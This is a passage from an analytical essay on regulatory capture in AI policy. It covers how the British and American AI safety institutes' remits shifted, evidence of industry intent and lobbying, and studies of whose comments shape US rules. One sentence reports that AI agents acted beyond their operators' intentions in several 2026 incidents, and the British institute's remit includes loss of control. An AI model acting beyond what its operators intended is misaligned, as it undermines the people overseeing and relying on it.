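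The British and American AI safety institutes have no such text. The prime minister announced the British one on 26 October 2023, and a week later Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the government was publishing a paper on the institute's functions and scope. The American institute dates from November 2023. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported that it was set up to support tasks that President Biden had given the Commerce Department in an executive order. A later government can rewrite a policy paper or an executive order without the legislature's approval, so the closest thing either institute has to a fixed mandate is what its founders wrote down.

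### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It listed four areas that early tests would probably cover:

- capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, for instance in cyber-crime or biology
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy
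- the safety and security of the AI systems themselves
- loss of control, where people can no longer restrain a system's behaviour

The paper also stated that both safety and security were in scope.

In February 2025, the UK government's announcement *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas, so in practice this removed only bias, which had been part of the second area. The government added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Research into cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons continued.

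The concern with loss of control also survived. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, reported that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents over the summer, some of which the AI Security Institute had disclosed. Some work on AI's effects on society survived too. The institute's website features a large study of how AI models persuade people, and the founding paper had listed persuasion under both misuse and effects on society.

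Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If the baseline is what the institute planned to do, its founding paper contradicts them, but they could still be right about what it had actually done. An analyst could check this by counting the tests for bias that the institute ran before and after February 2025. If it had run almost none before then, the announcement dropped a plan but changed little of the institute's work.

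The verdict also depends on whether the analyst measures the institute or the whole government. Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. The government moved the work if spending on those programmes rose as the institute withdrew, and did less of it if spending stayed flat.

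### The American institute

ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described the US AI Safety Institute's remit as all AI risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

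The centre would now focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and became what NIST (2025) called industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

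| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Focus on bias and discrimination | Public safety and individual rights as named areas of risk |
| Added | Criminal misuse team; partnership with the defence laboratory | Role as industry's main contact; assessment of adversaries' AI; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |
| Kept | Research on weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and persuasion | Testing for national security risks; voluntary cooperation with developers; place within NIST |

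The centre changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still has the passages that Broadband Breakfast quoted in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming came with a new remit and the 2026 one with hardly any change, so an analyst can learn little from a new name.

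An agency's work can also change while its remit stays the same. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The month before, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Counting publications would reveal a change that the remit does not show, but the count falls to zero whether the centre is testing less or keeping its results private, so outsiders can no longer tell how far its work has drifted.

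### How the verdict changes with the baseline

Measuring only against statutes would show no departure in either country, because neither had a statutory mandate to depart from. Given this gap in the measure, the result is not evidence that either government served the public interest.

Both bodies now study a narrower range of risks than their founding documents set out, and the American one has also taken on work for the industry's benefit abroad. But the British paper let the institute adjust its activities within its mission, and it described the four areas only as likely. The institute's mission has since become to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the AI Security Institute page on the government's website. Bias would fit within either version of the mission. How to judge the British change therefore depends on whether the baseline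 is the mission or the list of tests.

Writers on the American change disagreed in a similar way. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission that had support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition. Both readings have some support, because the institute's testing survived but some of its aims did not.

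Judged by majority preference, the changes fall between repeal by a legislature and erosion by an agency, because elected politicians ordered them but no legislature voted on them. An analyst would want to know whether the winning party had promised the changes and whether voters wanted them.

A poll modeled on the Harris questions, asking whether people want stricter regulation of AI, would not settle this. The British founding paper says that the institute "is not a regulator", and the 2025 announcement changed which risks it studies. Someone could want much stricter rules and still approve of moving researchers from bias to biological weapons. A more useful poll would ask people to divide a fixed budget among bias, crime, weapons and loss of control, using the same wording before and after the change. Even that would show only whether the government had followed public opinion, not who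 had persuaded the government, whether respondents understood the risks, or how much weight to give the people whom biased systems harm most, who may be a minority.

Cost-benefit analysis could in principle compare the two kinds of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the British institute has £5 million to spend. Tests for bias would spare 100,000 people an average loss of £150, a benefit of £15 million. Tests for criminal misuse would reduce the yearly chance of an attack costing £20 billion by one in 1,000, a benefit of £20 million. Moving the money from bias tests to misuse tests would then benefit the public by £5 million. If the misuse tests reduced the chance by only one in 2,000, they would be worth £10 million, and the same move would cost the public £5 million. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare attack that precisely, so two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions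 about the same decision.

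## Finding intent and action

Analysts may agree that a policy has moved away from the public interest but disagree about who moved it. If the British government was wrong to stop its AI institute from working on bias, it could have made that mistake without any company's influence. The last part of Carpenter and Moss's test therefore covers what the special interest wanted, what it did, and how much of the shift it caused.

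The intent has to come before the outcome. The firm must also have acted knowingly, which is hard to prove. An executive who lobbies against safety tests may sincerely believe that the tests would delay medical research. A strict reading of the requirement would clear every company whose staff believed their own arguments, and people easily believe arguments that suit their employer. It is more workable to ask whether the firm knew which policy it was requesting and requested it for its own benefit. Whether that policy harmed the public is a separate question, to be judged against the baseline.

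To judge whether a firm caused an appreciable part of a shift, an analyst needs to estimate what would have happened without the firm's actions. Suppose a draft rule requires 20 AI developers to test their models, and the final rule covers only eight. Developers lobbied for the change, but a budget cut would have led the agency to reduce the list to 12 anyway. Lobbying then explains four of the 12 developers dropped, or a third of the shift. Carpenter and Moss set no minimum share, though a third would probably count as appreciable. In a real case, the analyst would have to estimate how many developers the rule would have covered without lobbying, using the agency's files or similar rules on which nobody lobbied.

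### Richard Olney's letter

On 28 December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, wrote to Charles Perkins, the president of a railroad. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the Interstate Commerce Commission five years earlier, because "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney argued that the courts had already limited the Commission so much that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, yet its existence satisfied the public demand for supervision. He also expected it to favor the railroads more as it aged.

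Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, though it looks very incriminating, contains only a prediction by one observer who may have had a stake in the matter. Bernstein and Huntington both drew on it, and a speaker later repeated it on the floor of the US Senate.

The letter is fairly good evidence of intent, because Olney was writing privately to a man who had no reason to want flattery about the public interest. But it records what a lawyer thought a railroad president should want, not what Perkins or the other presidents decided. It is poor evidence of action, because Olney's only specific advice was to refrain from doing something, and he did not explain how the railroads should "utilize" the Commission. It cannot be evidence of effect, because he was writing about the future.

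Other records show that the railroads appealed against the Commission's rulings. Landry and Stone write in *The Trans-Missouri Case* that the Supreme Court considerably reduced the Commission's powers in the decade after 1887, upholding it in only one case. The appeals were industry action with a clear effect, but the railroads would not have kept appealing against a commission that was already doing what they wanted. Whether their victories in court amounted to corrosive capture depends on the baseline, because if the judges read the statute correctly, the railroads won only what Congress had already given them.

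The Commission's later conduct also does not fit Olney's prediction well. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* relays an argument that inflation and the Commission's rulings together sharply lowered real railroad rates after 1897. The average price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by nearly 24% while the railroads' costs soared, and they had to borrow because they could not raise their rates. If that is right, the Commission was costing the railroads money for years after Olney expected it to start protecting them. In 1952, Huntington judged that the Commission did eventually serve the railroads. Olney may have been right in the long run, but we can't use his letter to explain something that happened decades later.

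### Ranking the records

Olney's letter is still the best kind of record for proving intent, an internal document that its author did not expect outsiders to read. The table ranks the main kinds of record by how strongly a typical example would support a charge of capture.

| Record, strongest first | Intent | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Strong, if somebody wrote them before the decision | Often strong | Sometimes strong, if officials explain why they changed a rule |
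| Meeting logs | Weak | Strong evidence of access | Weak, though dates can show that a change followed a meeting |
| Lobbying filings | Weak | Strong | Almost none |
| Campaign spending | Moderate | Strong, but distant from any one rule | Almost none |
| Public statements | Moderate | Weak | Almost none |

A company's internal emails can prove what it wanted, but the company may exaggerate its own influence, as lobbyists have reason to do when they report to the client who pays them. An official's email to a colleague is better evidence of that influence, for instance if it explains that the agency dropped a requirement because a developer had complained. Internal documents also reach the public selectively, through leaks, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Carpenter and Moss criticise early scholars of capture for relying on "especially juicy tidbits from the historical record".

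A meeting log shows who met whom and when, but seldom what they said. Uncaptured agencies hold such meetings too, so a log is useful mainly when the agency's position had been stable and then changed soon after a meeting.

Lobbying filings in the United States show how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but companies don't have to declare which outcome they sought. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used filings to report that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, that its main subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials. The filings don't show whether Anthropic wanted the safety standards to be stricter or looser.

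Campaign spending shows which candidates a donor prefers, and sometimes why. But donors usually support a candidate for positions on many issues, and often the candidate already agreed with them. Public statements are the weakest evidence because companies write them for an audience. They are stronger evidence when they embarrass the speaker or contain an open threat.

These ranks describe typical records, so good minutes of a meeting are better evidence than a vague email. Weak records can also support one another if they come in the right order. A filing that names a subject, a meeting on that subject, and a change in the draft the following week are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone.

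### What experts reported in early 2024

Because much lobbying happens in private, some researchers have interviewed people who work close to it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many tasks. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes.

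The researchers found their experts through government and civil society employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals. They sought people of varied backgrounds and ideologies, but invited nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society, three with people at European Union organisations and one with a British expert. One was a group interview, so there were more than 17 experts. The sample was not random, and it left out the people whose conduct was in question, though they would have had reason to deny any wrongdoing.

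Wei and colleagues first asked experts, who named 14 distinct goals, what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted to prevent harm, but they differed on other goals. Some named innovation or competitiveness, and others named community empowerment or legal certainty. This disagreement would make it hard to choose a baseline for the public interest from their views.

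The researchers then showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or appointments | 10 |
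| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality and speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

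Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Most feared corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered companies using regulation against their competitors. One expert thought developers were not yet trying to build barriers to competition because their products had not succeeded commercially. That reasoning is weaker now, since by mid-2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

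The counts are evidence of what informed people believed about industry action. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, but that does not mean a company changed the agenda on 15 occasions, and several experts may have had the same well-known episode in mind. Showing them a list of channels probably also prompted some answers they would not have volunteered. Wei and colleagues do not try to measure the effect of industry action, and they warn against concluding from their results that anyone has captured American AI policy.

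The experts did supply leads an investigator could follow. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models, which others can download and adapt, and by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Both are specific requests, and anyone can look up the results. One European interviewee described efforts to move legal duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them. Agenda-setting is harder to investigate but more relevant to a shift in AI priorities. One expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers that framed which harms from AI mattered most. A company that succeeded at this could change a government's priorities without asking for a rule.

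### Counting mechanisms in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of capture in published news. They first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, based on earlier literature and the discussions of seven experts who met weekly for more than ten months. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over other companies in the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers then searched 100 articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

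The 100 articles came from two sources. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection of articles that the experts had chosen because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, the researchers kept only articles from Reuters, which ranked as the most reliable in an earlier comparison of news sites. They then selected articles by title and sampled from those.

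The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones (about two of 75), and the gap was similar for revolving doors. Since experts in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews considered advocacy an important channel, the Reuters figure probably reflects what a news agency prints more than how often companies lobby. Reporters around a summit can easily quote an executive who says that regulation stifles innovation, but they rarely hear what the executive tells an official in private, so it is unsurprising that influence over public debate was the most common category. On their research group's website, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, which obscures the difference between the two sources.

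Two researchers read each article independently. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and had none in common in the remaining 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 mechanisms to choose from and possibly several in one article, but complete disagreement on more than a third of the articles suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Each pair then discussed every difference and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a recognised method for such material and it caught simple oversights, but another team using the same list could easily reach a total quite different from 249.

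Birhane and colleagues counted reports of conduct that might contribute to capture. They state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms they found had any effect on regulation. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the paper as having found 249 cases of capture, although its title and its call to treat the problem as an emergency make that mistake easy.

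Some of that conduct falls outside the three-part test. One mechanism on the list is hype, or promoting an AI system's abilities without good evidence. A company that exaggerates to attract customers or investors may deceive them, but it has not changed any regulation. Several other mechanisms involve breaking or evading the law. A developer that violates privacy law is disobeying a rule that still stands, and a fine from the regulator would be evidence against capture. Another mechanism, officials adopting the industry's framing, can occur without any action by the industry, because officials may have reached the same opinion themselves.

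The boundary is not always clear. One of Wei's interviewees described a strategy, which they associated with Uber, of breaking the rules on such a scale that the authorities have to legalise the business. A firm that does this is trying to change regulation, and if it succeeds against the public interest, its law-breaking would count as the action that the test requires. By contrast, another interviewee, discussing how Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, blamed years of weak enforcement in the technology industry on officials who did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. On that account, the regulators failed without having been captured. Hype can also matter if a company uses it to persuade legislators that a safety law would deprive the country of an enormous benefit. The 27 mechanisms are most useful as a list of places to look,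 but an investigator still has to connect the conduct to a decision.

Birhane and colleagues also cite some stronger evidence. They quote Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, which used documents it had obtained to argue that technology companies had weakened safety duties in EU rules and won exemptions for important products. The group is not neutral, but others can check whether the dates and wording in the documents support its argument.

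### Lobbying and election money

Spending is the easiest industry action to count. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both company records at the time. In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI, spent $1.25 million. The older technology companies spend much more. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) put Meta's third-quarter total at $5.9 million, the highest of any large technology firm.

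Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying between January and March. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in the same quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Both totals cover lobbying on every subject, including social media and taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to count only AI-related work, and found that lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for it in 2025. That figure overlaps with the others, so adding them would count some money twice.

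Much more money is going into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to groups affiliated with the industry ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Others are "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, so the true total could be higher. Campaign Legal Center favours tighter limits on money in politics, but its estimate is consistent with how openly the donors have acted. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them.

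The closest comparable figure for the European Union measures access. One of Wei's interviewees cited Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. The EU was then negotiating the AI Act, so both companies and the Commission had good reason to meet. The figure shows that other groups had fewer of these meetings, but not how many of them asked for one or what either side wanted.

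### Why spending says little about effect

These sums prove action, and the election money is also decent evidence of intent. But they are poor evidence of capture, partly because nearly every large industry spends money in the same way. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Fortune that companies in all sectors of the economy want friends in Washington. An industry is almost as likely to have a record of lobbying without capture as with it.

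Companies also lobby against one another. In 2025 Anthropic publicly supported strict limits on exports of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, opposed them. Together the two companies spent $3.22 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. An analyst who looked only at that total could conclude that AI companies had paid for whatever the government decided on chips, even though one of the two would have lost. Developers and deployers also disagree about who should carry the legal duties for a general-purpose model, and each would prefer that the other did. An industry's total spending may well be highest when its members disagree most, because each side has to counter the other's lobbying.

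Such a fight doesn't rule out capture, since Carpenter and Moss allow for capture by part of an industry. But the analyst then has to sort the money by the position it supported. American filings omit the position, so the analyst must rely on public statements, letters to agencies and leaked drafts, which are incomplete and sometimes misleading. Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

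The direction of causation is also uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Companies facing a threat spend more, so heavy lobbying can be a sign that an industry is losing. An industry that had fully captured its regulator might need to spend very little. A researcher who compared spending with policy over time could therefore find that spending was highest in the years when the rules became stricter, and wrongly conclude that lobbying had no effect. Without the lobbying, the rules might have become even stricter.

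Donors can influence policy by threatening to spend money, even if they never spend it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy" and oppose those it considered hostile to American technology. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If some of them quietly dropped plans for a bill, the announcement had a large effect that does not appear in spending records. Highly visible spending can also have no effect, for example if the same donors later spent $20 million on a candidate who had opposed AI rules for years and would have won anyway.

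Comparing the votes of politicians who did and didn't receive industry money is a weak test, because donors choose politicians who already agree with them. Following the same politician over time is better. Suppose a state senator sponsored two AI safety bills, a super PAC then announced a campaign against lawmakers who sponsored such bills, and the senator withdrew both a month later. Donors' preference for like-minded politicians can't explain that change. An investigator would still need to check whether the senator's constituents had turned against the bills, whether a federal law had made them pointless, and what the senator told colleagues at the time.

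## Testing whose requests policy follows

Spending records don't show what a company asked for or whether it got it, but the public record of how a regulation was made often does. Before a US agency issues a regulation, it generally has to publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them, a procedure called notice and comment. A researcher can compare the comments with the final rule and count how many of each group's requests the agency granted. Policy shows one-sided responsiveness if it moves toward one group's requests but not toward those of groups that disagree with it.

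The researcher collects the requests that groups made before the decision, keeps those on which the groups disagree, records which ones the government adopted, and compares how often each group got what it asked for. The requests have to predate the decision because a company that likes a rule may claim afterwards to have wanted it all along. Requests that every group supports are left out because their adoption can't show whom the government listens to.

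Dropping undisputed requests also removes many trivial ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters asked for a substantive change. A trade association that sent 30 corrections to definitions and lost on everything important could still have a high adoption rate.

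### Deciding what counts as adoption

Agencies rarely answer a request with a plain yes or no. *DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to compare comments with 1,000 provisions of proposed and final rules, and sorted the results into four categories. The final rule adopted the commenter's wording in 13.8% of cases and met the concern in the agency's own words in 15.8%. In 35.0% it covered the same topic with no sign of influence, and in 35.4% the agency rejected the suggestion. Counting the third category as a success would wrongly raise the success rate from about 30% to 65%.

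Fan and Yao (2026) showed in *Who Gets Heeded?* that these tests can also go wrong by treating a small change in wording as a small change in substance. They split proposed rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines, thresholds and reporting duties, and used software to measure how similar each one was to its final version. Among 116 obligations that had drawn a lot of comment, the software classed 58 as lightly edited. When the two researchers read the texts themselves, without seeing the software's labels, they put only 15 in that category. Nearly all the rest had changed what companies had to do. Changing "30 days" to "300 days", for example, barely alters the wording but gives a company ten times as long to comply.

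The coder also has to know who made each request. The government had removed organisations' names from the data that Fan and Yao used, so they inferred the type of commenter from the title of each comment. One method classed 28.6% of comments as coming from organisations, and a stricter method classed 14.4% that way.

### What studies of American rules have found

Early studies found little evidence that taking part in rulemaking gave business more influence than other groups. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite, mentions one by Marissa Golden in 1998 and another by David Nixon, Robert Howard and Jeff DeWitt in 2002, on comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019), a review, lists Golden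 among scholars who thought that agencies seldom make major changes after publishing a draft. That could explain the finding, because no group's comments can have had much effect if the draft hardly changed.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and reached a different result. Only comments from business influenced the content of the final rules, and that influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. Susan Yackee's review describes a related study of 40 rules from four agencies, in which coders read the drafts, the final rules and almost 1,500 comments. The rules tended to move in the direction that commenters had requested.

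The finding about business's share of the comments has two possible explanations. An agency may give way to business because business is powerful, or because everyone who writes in makes the same request and the agency reasonably concludes that nobody objects. Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at requests that some commenters opposed.

*Comments That Count* (2026) examined letters to the SEC about corporate governance rules. Letters from publicly traded companies were more likely than others to lead to changes that matched their position, particularly when they asked for rules that favoured managers. The SEC also cited their letters more often in its final rules. The companies that wrote often had weaker governance. This is closer to evidence of capture than a general tilt toward business would be, because the companies with most to fear from a stricter rule were among those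 asking for a looser one.

But a citation is much weaker evidence than a change. Alexander Love studied 854 rules that federal agencies issued between 2017 and 2023, and found that about two-thirds of the citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of Love's article, agencies often cite comments that they go on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while they keep control of the policy. A researcher who counted citations would therefore overestimate the influence of the very groups that people suspect of capture. Even where the text did change, the agency may have had another reason for changing it.

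Fan and Yao's results show how often that could happen. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5% of the others, and most of the obligations it revised had drawn no comment. An agency may also change a draft because of a White House review, a lawsuit or its own staff's second thoughts. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference between heavily and lightly discussed ones was small enough to be due to chance. Whether commenters had supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference.

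These results are compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, because Fan and Yao measured whether the text changed, not whether it changed in the direction a particular group wanted. But they mean that an adoption rate has to be compared with what the agency would have done without the requests. If an agency would have loosened half its deadlines anyway, an industry that asked for looser deadlines and got half of them may have had no influence.

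### Why a gap in adoption rates is not yet capture

Business may win more often because it sends better comments. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies can usually afford to produce such comments, but most individuals can't.

A bias toward business could be good for the public. Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking is Biased in Favor of Regulated Firms*, thinks it plausible that the bias offsets officials' inclination to regulate too much, though he stresses that nobody has tested this. Yackee also warns that an advantage for business in rulemaking does not necessarily mean capture. An adoption study measures whether policy moved toward the industry, which is one part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Whether policy also moved away from the public interest depends on the baseline.

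An agency that appeared to follow a company's comment may instead have been following a senator who wrote in support of it. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that lobbying coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, and that legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by private interests.

### An invented example

Suppose that before a newly elected government writes an AI policy, industry makes 40 requests and other groups make 60, all of them disputed. The government adopts 22 of industry's requests (55%) and 9 of the others' (15%), a gap of 40 percentage points.

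However, the governing party had published a platform before the election. A researcher sorts the requests by whether that platform already contained them.

| | Industry | Other groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 22 of 40 (55%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 40 points |
| Already in the platform | 20 of 24 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | None |
| Not in the platform | 2 of 16 (13%) | 4 of 54 (7%) | About 5 points |

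Once a request was in the platform, it made no difference who had sent it: the government kept five-sixths of its promises to both industry and the other groups. Industry did better overall because 60% of its requests were already in the platform, against 10% of the other groups' requests. Among requests outside the platform, industry's success rate was five points higher, but that gap is too small to mean much with so few cases. With one fewer success, industry's rate there would have been 6%, slightly below that of the other groups.

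On this evidence, the government was carrying out the programme it had been elected on, which industry happened to favour. The 40-point gap alone would have been badly misleading.

### When the control hides capture

Industry may also have influenced the party's platform. If companies persuaded the party to adopt their requests before the election, comparing only requests with the same platform status removes the influence the researcher is looking for. In that case, statisticians call the platform a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. Controlling for a mediator makes a real cause look weak. It would be like testing whether a bribe affected a judge's verdict by comparing only cases in which the judge had already promised the same verdict.

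Dates can help show which positions a party held independently. Suppose party records show that 12 of industry's 24 platform requests were absent from the platform's first draft and were added only after companies asked for them. The government later adopted ten of those 12. The researcher can't treat the late additions as the party's own positions, so all 12 move into the group of requests that were never in the platform. Industry now has 12 successes out of 28 in that group, or 43%, while the other groups still have four out of 54, or 7%. The gap is again about 35 points.

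This doesn't settle the matter, because the party may have been about to add those 12 items anyway, or the companies may have convinced it with good arguments. Voters also saw the finished platform and elected the party. If the baseline is majority preference, that is some evidence of what the majority wanted, though few probably chose the party for its AI policy. A careful study would report the gap with and without the control. The figure without the control probably overstates industry's influence, and the figure with the control may understate it. Which is closer to the truth depends on how the platform came about.

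### Requests that leave no comment

Comments also come late. Companies may have been talking to an agency's staff for months before it publishes a draft. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2011) reports that court rulings have led many US departments to restrict private conversations with lobbyists after the draft is published, but that no similar restriction applies beforehand. Early influence also tends to last, because judges are wary of a final rule that goes beyond what the public could expect from the draft.

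To study this stage, Yackee chose 19 rules from seven transport agencies. Each had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule, so there was a record of who was interested early. She tracked 133 of these parties through a telephone survey and government documents, and interviewed 15 officials. She found that private conversations sometimes influenced the content of proposals, even after she accounted for more public forms of participation. She also found suggestive evidence that these conversations helped get some rules withdrawn. Other rules may work differently, because an agency that issues an advance notice is inviting early contact. Some of the evidence also comes from the participants' own accounts.

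An adoption study can understate the influence of an industry that won concessions before the draft rule was published. Suppose a draft covers ten disputed points, and companies have already won eight of them in private. During the comment period they ask for the other two and get neither. Their opponents ask the agency to reverse the eight and succeed on two. Counting changes to the draft, the opponents won 25% of their requests and industry won none, yet the final rule follows industry's wishes on six of the ten points. The researcher can avoid this mistake by measuring change from the policy that existed before the draft, and by counting a comment in favour of the draft as a request to keep it.

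A rule that companies have blocked altogether is harder to find. It never becomes final, so any sample of final rules leaves it out, and the industry's greatest success isn't counted in its adoption rate.

Lobbyists can also act after the comment period. Simon Haeder and Yackee studied reviews by the White House office that checks many regulations just before agencies issue them. Among contentious rules from 2005 to 2011 that were lobbied during this review, the content changed by 18% on average, according to Yackee's 2019 article. A researcher who compared only the comments with the final rule could credit a comment with a change that came from a White House meeting.

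Sometimes there are no comments to study. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that six American science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration, 182 of them without public notice and comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's science policies, published the count. Skipping the comment period removes the easiest way to find out whose requests those rules followed, but it doesn't show that industry wrote them.

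### The comments on America's AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and in February his science office asked the public what the plan should contain. In April the White House published the 10,068 responses, an unusually large record of what people wanted from AI policy before the government decided it. The plan appeared on 23 July.

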